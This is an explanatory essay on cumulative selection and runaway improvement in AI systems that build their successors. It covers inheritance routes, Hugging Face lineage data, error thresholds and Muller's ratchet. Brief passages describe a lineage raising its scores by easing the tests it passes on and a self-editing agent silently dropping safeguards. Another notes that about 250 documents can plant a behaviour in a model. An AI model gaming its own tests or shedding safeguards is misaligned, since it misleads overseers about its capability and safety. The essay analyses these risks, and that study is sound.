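# Cumulative selection and runaway improvement among AI systems that train their successors

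## What cumulative selection is and what would count as runaway improvement

Cumulative selection is repeated selection in which each round starts from the inherited results of the round before, so that small improvements build on one another. Biologists use it to explain how organs as intricate as the eye could arise without a designer. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems help to write the code, generate the data and run the training that produce later AI systems. A successor is a system produced wholly or partly by an earlier one, and a chain of successors forms a lineage. If the better variants in a lineage leave more successors, and those successors keep whatever made their parents better, capability could rise over many generations without anyone having planned it. Some writers also expect the rise to accelerate, because each improvement would help to produce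 the next one faster. Evidence that capability is rising is not enough to show that kind of acceleration.

### Guessing and building

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the standard illustration in a popular 1986 book. The task is to produce the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters counting the spaces, from 27 symbols (the capital letters and a space). There are 27^28 possible phrases, or about 1.2 × 10^40. In single-step selection, a typist types whole phrases at random and checks each one against the target. Each attempt starts from scratch, so a near miss doesn't help the next one. A typist working this way would almost certainly need far longer than the age of the universe to produce the phrase.

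Dawkins then changed the procedure. His program took a random phrase, copied it many times with occasional errors, picked the copy closest to the target, however slight its advantage, and bred the next batch from that one. Three runs reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 rounds. By round 30, the first run had produced METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL. The copying errors were still random, but the program succeeded because it kept each partial success and varied it.

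Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in one way, because the program compares every copy with a distant final target and evolution has no such target. The warning applies less to AI, since developers often select models against a fixed test. But the phrase game then illustrates breeding toward a fixed target, where improvement stops once the target is reached.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, turns the illustration into a definition. Cumulative selection, on his account, is a random search that finds an adaptation in reasonable time by accumulating small changes. "Reasonable" has an exact sense here: if the adaptation consists of L small changes, the time needed to find it must grow more slowly than exponentially in L. His own model is a combination lock with 23 wheels (the weasel phrase without its spaces), each showing one of 26 letters, and a wheel locks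 once it shows the right letter. With b letters, L wheels and a chance p that a wrong wheel comes right on a given try, the expected number of tries is

- b^L for blind guessing,
- L/p − (L − 1) if the wheels must come right in a fixed order,
- about (ln L + 0.58)/p if they may come right in any order.

At one try per second, blind guessing takes around 10^25 years. Fixed order takes just under ten minutes, and free order takes about a minute and a half.

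Random guessing finds only short sequences, even with a huge number of tries. A billion tries can be expected to find a sequence of about six letters, and a billion guessers making a billion tries each can together be expected to find one of about twelve. Similarly, a thousand AI agents making independent attempts at a hard problem are still doing single-step selection if nobody feeds the best attempt into the next round.

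Some repeated selection only looks cumulative. Arthur uses an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which beads are poured through a cylinder fitted with finer and finer meshes. The last mesh alone would give the same result, because no new beads appear along the way. The same is true of putting a fixed set of finished AI models through harder and harder tests. Selection becomes cumulative when someone builds the next set of models from the winner.

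### What there is to vary in an AI system

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, usually called the model, which is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine which output each input produces. To train the model, a program repeatedly feeds it examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each adjustment can be written as s → s − η∇L, where s is the weights, L is the measured error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step.

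Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights, so the successor begins as a copy and diverges from the original as it trains. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs and need not transfer any weights. A scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent able to run programs, look things up and work through a task in many steps. A developer or an AI system can edit a scaffold much like any other text.

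Arthur counts training itself as cumulative selection on the weights, because they vary from step to step and settings with a low error change little and so persist. A small learning rate, η, keeps the changes small. Training fits this description rather loosely, since each step follows a calculated direction and chance enters only through the random choice of examples. In any case, this selection happens while a single system is being made, whereas a lineage needs something to pass from a finished system to the next one. A laboratory that trained every new model from scratch, on data that no earlier model had influenced, could have a great deal of selection within training and still have no lineage.

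### Lewontin's conditions and what they leave out

The usual test for whether a population is under selection comes from Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's argument to variation (individuals differ), differences in reproduction (some kinds survive and multiply faster than others) and inheritance (parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too). Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission. The individuals don't have to be alive. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules in the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying. A resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the ordinary molecule took 4.1. The individuals also don't have to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they need are under selection if one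 divides faster. These conditions don't exclude AI models, some of which people copy and fine-tune far more often than others.

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions without changing, although he claimed that it would change as long as they held. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) shows this with a case taken from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which there are twelve individuals, four at each of three levels of some trait. Those at the top level leave the most offspring and those at the bottom the fewest. Offspring resemble their parents, with a heritability of 0.74 (the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parent), but they also tend to be slightly lower in the trait. This downward shift cancels the upward effect of selection, so the next generation again has four individuals at each level.

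In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, tall individuals have more offspring, and tall individuals have taller offspring, yet average height does not change. This is because the tall individual with very many offspring is not one of those that reliably pass on their height. Godfrey-Smith concedes that these are toy examples, but the same thing would happen if developers widely copied an AI model whose particular skill was lost in the copying.

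His version of inheritance is also undemanding, requiring only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from the two generations. Selection can therefore begin with inaccurate copying, but accumulation requires more. According to Arthur, it needs features that vary at random, states that persist for different lengths of time, and a rate of variation below the error threshold, the point beyond which copying errors destroy improvements before anything can build on them. He doesn't require a population or reproduction, so a single entity that keeps changing can qualify. This makes his account applicable to AI, where a lineage may consist of one system at a time, each replacing the last.

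Accumulation also requires a path of acceptable intermediate steps. Arthur's example is turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. This takes four changes if any string is allowed along the way. If every step must be an English word, it can be done in five (HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), but for other pairs of words there may be no path. Arthur calls his conditions sufficient, but his argument uses a model in which at least one usable path exists, so it seems safer to count the path as a further requirement. A redesign of an AI agent, for example, might improve the agent only once all its parts are in place, and make it worse until then. Selection will never reach that redesign if the evaluator (the test, person or process that decides which variants to keep) accepts only immediate gains.

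A designer who could see the whole redesign might jump straight to it, and the accounts differ on whether variation can be deliberate. Arthur requires it to be random, whereas Godfrey-Smith lets selection act on variation that somebody has aimed at an improvement, although selection then explains less of the result. The looser reading is surely the right one for AI, because systems that write code for their successors make deliberate changes as well as errors. Selection still matters when changes are deliberate. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* reports Godfrey-Smith's argument that even when intelligent individuals do the transmitting, selection makes a useful trait common, and the more individuals have it, the more likely one of them is to find the next step. This argument requires many holders of the trait, so it doesn't apply to a lineage kept as a single system.

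### Butler, Good, and Farmer and Belin

Samuel Butler applied the idea of selection to machines in June 1863, four years after the *Origin of Species*, in a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* that he signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* follows machinery from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*. It proposes that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, which means that the machines' users do the selecting. Butler noticed that machines already helped to make machines, but he thought that their reproduction would stay in human hands, at least until they developed reproductive organs of a kind that people could hardly yet imagine.

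The statistician I. J. Good described a different mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. His better-known 1965 version, quoted on organism.earth, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

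This argument doesn't involve selection, since a single machine with a single, better successor is enough to start the process. The argument also has a gap just before the word "unquestionably". Knowing that a machine can design a better one, we still can't infer how much better the successor will be or how long the next improvement will take. If each successor is harder to improve on than the one before, the gains could continue but shrink.

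In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1991) expected artificial organisms to have at least partial conscious control over their own reproduction. This would give their evolution a Lamarckian component, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, and would make change extremely rapid. Their claim is about speed and doesn't commit them to growth without limit.

### Three claims, and two meanings of "explosive"

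Arguments about self-improving AI tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that selection occurs, meaning that some variants leave more successors, or attract more computing power for their lineage, and the successors resemble them. Counting successors and comparing them with their parents would establish this. Selection can occur without capability improving, because variants may spread by being cheap to run or pleasant to use.

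Showing that gains accumulate requires evidence that later improvements depend on earlier ones and that a single round of selection could not have reached the same results.

The claim that improvement runs away is much stronger than the claim that it accumulates. Improvement is runaway when each gain makes the next gain of the same proportion come sooner, so that growth is faster than exponential for as long as this continues. The gains themselves must shorten the wait, so a laboratory that improves its models faster every year because it hires more people and buys more chips does not meet this standard.

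"Explosive" can also mean either rapid or unbounded, which don't always go together. If some measure of capability doubles every twelve months, its growth is exponential, which is fast and has no built-in ceiling, but it isn't runaway. If the doublings take twelve months, then six, then three, and so on, growth is runaway, and on paper infinitely many doublings fit into two years, though any real process would hit some limit first. If each doubling takes three times as long as the last (twelve months, then thirty-six, then a hundred and eight), capability still rises without limit, but ever more slowly.

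The weasel phrase improves quickly and then stops. Progress on Arthur's lock slows as it nears the end. When all 23 wheels are wrong, the next try has about a 59% chance of fixing at least one, but when only one wheel is left, the chance is about 4%. Fast early progress is therefore weak evidence that a process can improve without limit.

Lo and Zhao (2026) give Farmer and Belin's claim about speed a mathematical form in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, a population must adapt to a changed environment in which one behaviour is best. It can adapt by selection alone, by selection plus inherited learning, or by what they call agent-directed evolution, where individuals also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is fastest and selection alone is slowest. Testing more variants always helps, but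 in the most favourable case the benefit grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. On harder problems, the benefit levels off.

The model supports the claim that improvement can be "rapid", but it can't test whether improvement can be "unbounded", because it assumes a best possible behaviour. Measured scores can also mislead. Lo and Zhao find that when the evaluator has the wrong target, extra search brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the scores keep rising.

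A reader can judge a particular case, such as a laboratory's announcement that its AI is improving itself, by taking the checks in the following order. If the case fails an early check, the later ones usually don't matter.

1. What does the successor inherit from its maker? It might be weights, training data or scaffold code. If it is nothing, there is no lineage.
2. How accurate is the copying? A faint family resemblance is enough for selection, but accumulation needs errors to stay below the threshold.
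3. How much does training lose? Distillation has to rebuild a skill in the new model, and the average successor may fall short of the parent that the evaluator picked, as in Brandon's population of twelve.
4. Who or what does the selecting, and does it reward capability or something else?
5. Do the gains last, and does the next round start from them? This includes whether a path of useful intermediate steps leads anywhere further.
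6. Does each gain shorten the wait for the next proportional gain, once one has allowed for extra money, chips and staff?

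## Identifying what an AI system passes to its successor

The first check is to name the parent, the successor and whatever passes from one to the other. A system can do a lot of work on its successor without passing anything on. For example, an AI agent might fix a bug in the program that feeds data to a new model. The agent helped to make that model, but any competent engineer would have made the same repair, and the model would have come out the same. When laboratories report how much of their code AI writes, they are measuring this kind of contribution, which doesn't imply inheritance.

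One way to tell whether a parent passes a trait to its successor is to ask whether changing the trait in the parent would change the successor to match. If a parent that mistranslates a certain word writes the successor's training examples, the successor will probably pick up the same mistake, but a parent that only fixes bugs won't pass it on.

An agent that is unusually good at designing training runs might also produce a more capable model without giving it any weights or data. This is the mechanism in Good's argument about machines that design machines. The successor then inherits the design, and the chain continues only if the successor is also good at designing training runs.

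### Seven ways to produce a successor

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways a language model (a model that produces text) could reproduce. These are the first five rows of the table. The last two rows add routes that don't require the model to reproduce itself.

| Way | What the successor inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a generation | Time per generation |
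|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | A file copy | Seconds or minutes |
| Writing a program that trains a new model | The text of the program | Errors in writing the program out | A complete training run | Under a minute for the tiniest models |
| Copying and mutating weights | The weights, slightly altered | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Seconds or minutes |
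| Teaching a new model from the parent's outputs | Part of the parent's knowledge, and the program if the parent teaches that too | Chance in what the parent happens to produce | Generating billions of word fragments and training on them | Days for a small language model |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights, and the training text if the lineage passes it on | Changes to the training text | One fine-tuning run | Often hours or days |
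| Rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model | Code, prompts and tools | The model's edits, including its mistakes | Running the model to write and test the edits | Mostly the time that the tests take |
| Contributing to a laboratory's next model | Some mixture of generated data, code, design choices and perhaps weights | Decisions by staff and AI systems, new data, chance in training | A large training run and the staff to manage it | Usually months |

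A language model can't normally read its own weights, so to rebuild itself it needs a description that it can write out. Hintze borrows a solution from the mathematician John von Neumann, in which the description is used twice, as instructions and as text to copy. The parent model writes out a program. A computer runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text so that the new model can also write it out. Each model therefore inherits the program but not its parent's weights. If a program trained an excellent model that couldn't reproduce the program, the lineage would end there. Reproduction can be fast with very small models. One of Hintze's lineages went through 107 generations in an hour and a quarter.

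When each model instead copies its weights to its successor with small random changes, the weights are inherited, and the program that the model writes is only the tool that does the copying. A typing error in that program affects how the model builds its child but isn't passed on, because the child writes its own program. If the program text were inherited, an error that didn't break the program would reach the next generation and could go on to later ones.

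In teaching, the successor starts with random weights and trains to match what its parent produces. Hintze calculated the cost of this for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights and is among the smallest pre-trained language models available. Making one child from two billion tokens (word fragments) takes about two days on a data-centre chip, at a rental cost of $100 to $200, or about three days on a consumer graphics card. The developers of the original model trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, so the original run needed roughly 6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Training a much larger model from scratch on as much text takes correspondingly more operations, which is why a generation takes so long at a laboratory that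 does this.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch because the successor starts with its parent's weights, including the effects of any earlier fine-tuning. This is the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin expected. In ordinary fine-tuning, the new training text comes from outside the lineage. Hintze discusses, but did not test, a version in which the parent also passes on its training text, which varies from one generation to the next.

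When an agent rewrites its scaffold, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine (a coding agent that edits its own code), the model's weights stay the same. Every agent in the population shares whatever ability comes from those weights, so a successor that resembles its parent in that ability hasn't inherited it from the parent. If somebody swaps a better model into all the scaffolds, every agent improves at once, but that improvement doesn't come from the lineage's own edits.

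### Why an exact copy can't evolve

A model that copies its own file reproduces more faithfully than any organism does. But selection needs differences, and as Hintze points out, perfect copying adds none. If several different models all copied themselves exactly, selection among them would end once the best had replaced the rest, as with Neander's beads.

An agent may copy more than its weights, though. Suppose it also copies a folder of notes it has written about which methods work, and each copy adds to the notes before copying itself again. The notes can vary and accumulate even though the weights never change. Somebody who checked only the weight files would wrongly conclude that this lineage couldn't evolve.

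### Successors with many sources

Most of the table is written for a successor with one parent, but a laboratory's next model may learn from human writing, the outputs of several older models and code shared across the industry. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that developers already fine-tune populations of models on one another's output, and that in some documented cases model-generated text makes up more than 98% of the data used to shape a model's behaviour.

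When a model learns from several teachers and from human text, it is hard to tell what it inherited from each. It may resemble one teacher because that teacher passed on the trait, because both learned from the same human text, or because their developers used the same training code. The clean way to separate these explanations is to train a second model identically but without that teacher, which is expensive.

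A teacher's share of the training data is also a poor guide to its influence. Gilestro cites evidence that about 250 documents are enough to give a model a rare behaviour, whether the model has 600 million weights or 13 billion, even though the larger models are trained on twenty times more data. A source that supplies a tiny fraction of the text could therefore be the only parent that matters for one trait. Tracing the origin of a given trait probably makes more sense than looking for the parent of the whole model.

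How parents are combined also matters. When Gilestro trained a child on the average of its parents' outputs, the benefit of having several parents disappeared. This is blending inheritance, which the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used as an objection to Darwin. If only one parent has a useful trait, the child has it at half strength. After two more crosses with partners that lack the trait, only an eighth remains, so selection has little time to act. Keeping each parent's strongest contribution avoids this problem. In Gilestro's experiments with language models, combining specialists produced children that did better than every parent.

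When a model is made by merging others, which means averaging their weights, its parentage can sometimes be worked out afterwards. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses the fact that common merging methods are close to linear. If a merged model is 60% one parent and 40% another, a sample of its weights is close to a 60:40 mixture of the parents' weights at the same positions. For one merge with a published recipe, the method recovered the proportions to within 0.011. Nothing comparable is available when the parents contributed training text, because training doesn't add up its examples in this simple way.

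### What model families on Hugging Face show

The largest body of evidence about parent models and their successors comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download and modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models there, including each model's parent where one was listed. They compared the words in the models' metadata (licence, task, languages and so on) and model cards (documentation pages).

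Related models were more alike than pairs drawn at random, which meets Godfrey-Smith's undemanding condition for inheritance. However, two fine-tuned children of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. Copying with random errors would produce the opposite. If each child changes 10 of 100 traits at random, it differs from its parent in 10 traits and from its sibling in nearly 20. Siblings that are more alike than that must be changing in the same direction.

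Laufer and colleagues found that individual traits tended to change in particular directions. The licence changed in 15% of recorded parent-child links, generally from restrictive terms to permissive ones, and 84% of these changes follow a single ordering of the licences. The task changed in 23% of links. Children also tended to list fewer languages than their parents and to drift toward English, and their model cards were about half as long. Some of the similarity between siblings may come from how the models are recorded, because a fine-tuned model's metadata can include a tag naming its base model, which siblings would share but their parent would lack.

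The person who uploads the model chooses most of these traits. A licence isn't stored in the weights, and similar software generates similar documentation for unrelated models. The study is good evidence that developers' habits and tools lead successors to change in similar ways, but it doesn't measure whether a child keeps its parent's skill.

Whether a model can handle images as well as text is a trait closer to capability. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) tracked this trait in the same dataset. Among fine-tuned children of vision-language models, 65.9% were also labeled vision-language, compared with 0.218% (50 of 22,928) of fine-tuned children of text-generation models, a roughly 300-fold difference. The trait spread from a few founders, and a single parent model accounted for 28% of the links from one vision-language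 model to another. This is strong inheritance of a broad kind of ability, but the evidence comes from labels, which don't measure whether a child handles images better or worse than its parent.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, measured behaviour directly in 305 models. They gave every model the same 600 prompts, turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compressed the results into one short description per model. Fine-tuned models generally had descriptions close to those of the models they came from, and a classifier using the descriptions distinguished related pairs from random pairs with about 93% accuracy. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned one model on mathematics problems. Its distance from the original was 0.69 after 10 examples and 0.80 after 10,000, though most of the description kept its pattern. A child can therefore closely resemble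 its parent overall and still differ in the skill the parent was selected for.

Their map also includes Qwen models fine-tuned on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, so these models have two parents, one that supplied weights and one that supplied training examples. They sat near the other Qwen models, which suggests that the weights had more influence on general behaviour. But one cluster is weak evidence, and the DeepSeek outputs may have mattered more for the reasoning skills they were meant to teach.

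A model predicts text it trained on unusually well, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned child still does this for its parent's training examples. The method uses this inherited trace to work out which models descended from which, and in tests on 25 family trees it did so without access to the weights. But it assumes that each model has one parent, so it doesn't fit merged models or models with several teachers.

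All of the studies that start from recorded parentage are weakened by unreliable records. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the parent field on Hugging Face is optional and unverified, and more than 60% of models there document no parent. Cebrian found no recorded parent for about 60% of vision-language models, many of which may reuse the weights of an existing text model. A missing parent record is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained the model from scratch.

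### When something a lineage makes becomes part of it

AI systems also produce tools, tests and data that later systems use, and it isn't obvious which of these belong to the lineage and which are part of its surroundings. The biologist Paul Rainey offers a criterion. Evolution has occasionally joined things that once reproduced separately into a larger individual that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) argues that a new part of such an individual could instead come from inside a lineage, provided that the part reliably passes from parent to offspring along with the rest, so that the combination varies, reproduces and hands on its traits as a unit.

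Most things that lineages make don't meet this condition. Human tools and language have changed the course of human evolution but haven't produced a new kind of individual. By contrast, transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, began when cells from one animal escaped its control and became a separate lineage that spreads between hosts.

Rainey applies the criterion to people and AI, and describes three routes:

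- AI systems persist and shape human evolution without reproducing.
- AI systems reproduce as lineages of their own and form partnerships with people, much as separate species do.
- Each child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, so that the human and the AI pass down together.

Rainey also gives the example of firms, which vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system that could be copied to a new site and recruit new staff there, the firm could have descendants that resembled it. Market competition could then select among combinations of business and AI. Rainey acknowledges that his analysis of people and AI is speculative. The rule of transmission is the useful part, because it can be checked in cases much smaller than human evolution.

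A model may write a set of tests for judging new models. If a laboratory applies the same tests to every model it builds, the tests are part of the environment. But if each model revises the tests it received and passes its version to its own successor, the tests are part of what reproduces, and selection acts on the model and its tests together. Such a lineage could raise its scores by making its tests easier.

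Rainey puts today's language models in the non-reproducing group. Developers retrain and update them, and the improvements stay, but he calls this "persistence without descent". Arthur's account doesn't require reproduction, so the same process can count as cumulative selection. The disagreement matters mainly for claims about populations. A series of updates to one system can't be used to count each variant's successors, so fitness has to be defined another way, such as by how much computation the lineage receives.

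### Product names and deployed copies

Models in the same product series may not descend from one another. A company can give two models consecutive version numbers even if it trained the newer one from scratch, on different data and with a different design. It can also release several sizes of a model together after training each separately. Laufer and colleagues place the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-weight versions of Qwen1.5 in different families because Hugging Face lists each as its own base model. A newer model may still inherit traits from an older one in its series, for example if the older model wrote some of its training data, but establishing this requires evidence beyond the shared name.

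Family trees built from behaviour don't establish what one model passed to the next either. Wu and colleagues drew a tree that shows the succession from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as evolution within a family. Their method, neighbour-joining, groups models by similarity and will produce a tree from any set of distances, even between models with no common ancestor. Two models from one company may behave alike because the same team prepared similar data for both.

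The other common mistake is to count deployed copies as generations. A company that runs one model on 10,000 servers has 10,000 copies of a single variant. That number may partly reflect the model's fitness, since popular models get more computation, but the copying adds no rounds of selection and improvement. Even in a chain of 10,000 exact copies, each made from the one before, the last would be identical to the first. The chains recorded on Hugging Face, a few of which run to nearly 40 generations, may also overstate the rounds of improvement, because some links could be quantizations, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of model downloads went to models with two or more recorded rounds of derivation.

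## Checking whether copies are accurate enough

Gains can build up only if copying is accurate enough to preserve what successors inherit. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out exactly how accurate copying must be for genetic sequences. His result also applies to an AI system that writes out a program for its successor, because this kind of inheritance works like copying text. A system that trains its successor doesn't copy itself symbol by symbol, so that case needs a different measure, although much the same failures can occur.

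### Eigen's error threshold

Take a sequence of L symbols, and let q be the chance that copying preserves any one of them. If errors strike independently, a copy is free of errors with probability q^L. Suppose that one variant leaves s times as many copies as every other variant, that any error turns it into one of the others, and that no later error restores it. If this best variant makes up a share x of the population, its share after one round of copying is

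x′ = s q^L x / (s x + 1 − x)

The numerator counts accurate copies of the best variant, and the denominator counts all copies. The share stops changing when x′ = x, which gives

x = (s q^L − 1) / (s − 1)

The best variant therefore persists only if s q^L is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives a limit on length, L < ln s / (−ln q). When errors are rare, this limit is very nearly ln s / (1 − q).

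If the best variant leaves twice as many copies as the rest and copying gets one symbol in 10,000 wrong, the length limit is ln 2 / 0.0001, or about 6,900 symbols. At a length of 1,000 symbols, the best variant settles at 81% of the population. It settles at 21% at 5,000 symbols and 0.3% at 6,900, and it disappears at 7,000. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) stress this gradual decline in *Quasispecies Made Simple* because the usual name for what happens beyond the limit, "error catastrophe", suggests a sudden collapse.

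Accuracy matters much more than superiority in this formula. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the length limit tenfold. For faster reproduction to do the same, the best variant would have to leave 1,024 times as many copies as the rest instead of twice as many. At the same error rate, a variant with a 1% advantage could be only about 100 symbols long, which seems to be a problem for cumulative selection, since it works by small gains.

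However, the formula assumes that the rivals lose no offspring to errors. Bull and colleagues use a more general comparison. They give each variant a replacement rate, which is its number of offspring times the share that errors leave unchanged, and the variant with the higher rate wins. In one of their examples, the better variant has three offspring and its rival has two, but errors change twice as large a share of the better variant's offspring. When errors change half of the better variant's offspring and a quarter of the rival's, both have a replacement rate of 1.5. At any higher error rate, the rival takes over. If errors affected both variants equally, even a 1% advantage would be enough for the better variant to win.

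*Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) adds that the inverse relation between length and error rate holds only when one sequence is best and all the others are equally bad. Computer programs don't fit that description well, because many different pieces of code can do the same job, so the figure of 6,900 symbols is best treated as an illustration of how the limit works.

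The limit was a serious problem for early life. According to *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026), copying without proofreading gets roughly one symbol in 100 to 1,000 wrong, which limits sequences to about 100 to 1,000 symbols. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that a sequence that short can't hold the instructions for making error-correcting enzymes, but can't get any longer without them. AI systems avoid this paradox because the computers they run on already correct errors.

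### When every error is fatal

In Eigen's model, a damaged copy still reproduces, only more slowly. In a program, a single wrong character can stop the successor from running at all. A lineage whose errors are all fatal must satisfy a different condition, which is that the number of offspring times the chance of an exact copy exceeds 1:

n q^L > 1

The algebra is the same, but the condition now concerns whether the lineage survives. A variant can die out even without rivals, and it can lose to a rival while the population as a whole thrives.

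Suppose each system copies its 10,000-symbol program into three successors, with an average of one error per 10,000 symbols. The chance of an exact copy is 0.368, so each system has 1.10 working successors on average, and the lineage can grow. At 11,000 symbols, the average falls just below 1 and the lineage eventually dies out. Even with an average of 1.10, a lineage that starts from one system dies out about three times in four, because all the copies can fail while the lineage is small.

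A population can survive more copying errors when some of them are harmless. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010), in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, studied drugs that kill viruses by raising their mutation rate. They found that the highest average number of errors per copy that a population can survive is about ln n divided by the share of errors that do harm. With three offspring (n = 3), the limit is 1.1 errors per copy if every error is harmful and 2.2 if half are. For an AI lineage, L should therefore count only the symbols where an error can do harm, which excludes comments in code.

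### Small populations and Muller's ratchet

Mild errors can do lasting damage even when copying is accurate enough to meet both conditions. The geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out that in a small asexual population, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may, by chance, all fail to leave descendants free of additional harmful mutations. If back mutations are too rare to matter, this least-mutated class is permanently lost. The next-best class is then the best available until it is lost in the same way. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, and each loss is a click.

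Metzger and Eule (2013) explain in *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* that the ratchet's speed depends heavily on how many individuals are in the class with the fewest errors. In the standard model, each copy acquires U harmful errors on average, and each error lowers reproduction by a fraction d. In a large population, the error-free share settles at e^(−U/d). If U is 0.1 and d is 0.02, that share is about 0.7%. This is roughly 670 individuals in a population of 100,000, but only 7 in a population of 1,000, few enough that they can easily disappear by chance.

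Errors that do less harm make the best class smaller. If each error lowered reproduction by 10% instead of 2%, selection would remove damaged individuals faster, and about 370 of the 1,000 would be free of errors. An AI lineage is similarly vulnerable to faults that its evaluator barely detects. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold might drop one rarely used safeguard in one version and another in the next, while every version passes its tests.

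Mutational meltdown is the last stage of this decay. As harmful mutations accumulate, individuals leave fewer offspring and the population shrinks. A smaller population loses its best class more often, so it declines faster and eventually dies out. Laboratory experiments have shown the ratchet's effects in RNA molecules, RNA viruses, bacteria and yeast, according to *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*.

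A lineage kept as a single system is the extreme case, because its best class has one member. If each new version overwrites the old one, the first harmful change to get past the evaluator is a click. But developers, unlike organisms, can keep the old version and recover everything that was lost, provided that somebody notices the loss and goes back.

### Survival of the flattest

When copying errors are common, a variant that reproduces slowly can outcompete a faster one because errors do less damage to its offspring. This is called survival of the flattest because, on a fitness landscape, the slower variant occupies a low, broad peak and the faster one a tall, narrow peak.

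Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for the effect in biological evolution. Imagine individuals that differ in d traits. Fitness is highest at one combination of traits and falls away from it in a bell curve of width w. Each offspring differs from its parent in every trait by a random step of typical size σ. Let ν = σ²/w², so that ν is large when mutation steps are large compared with the width of the peak. A population centred on a peak of height f has the long-run growth factor

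λ = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

The part after f is the fraction of the growth that remains after mutation has scattered the offspring.

In an example with ten traits and two peaks, the taller peak has height 1 and ν = 1, so mutation steps are as large as the peak is wide. The expression in brackets is 0.382, and raising it to the fifth power gives a growth factor of about 0.008. The other peak is half as high, but its ν is 0.01, so steps are only a tenth of its width. Its expression in brackets is 0.905, which is 0.61 when raised to the fifth power. Multiplying that by the height of 0.5 gives a growth factor of about 0.30.

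The growth factor per generation is therefore about 37 times as large for the population on the lower peak. The heights are relative, so a growth factor below 1 does not necessarily mean extinction. If the tall peak represented ten offspring and the lower peak five, the population on the tall peak would shrink to 8% of its size each generation, while the population on the lower peak would triple.

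Which peak wins depends on the number of traits. With one trait, the growth factors are 0.62 for the tall peak and 0.48 for the broad one, so the tall peak wins. With two or more, the broad peak wins, because every extra trait gives the offspring another way to miss the narrower tall peak.

Experiments support the effect, at least when mutation rates are high. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how Wilke and colleagues tested it with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete inside a computer. They paired programs that shared an ancestor, one adapted to a high mutation rate and the other to a low one. The programs adapted to the low rate were fitter, but they lost to their partners once the mutation rate in the competition was high enough. The effect isn't universal, however. In simulations reported in *Evolution of Functional Diversification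 within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every pairing except one, where the steep population was already close to its error threshold.

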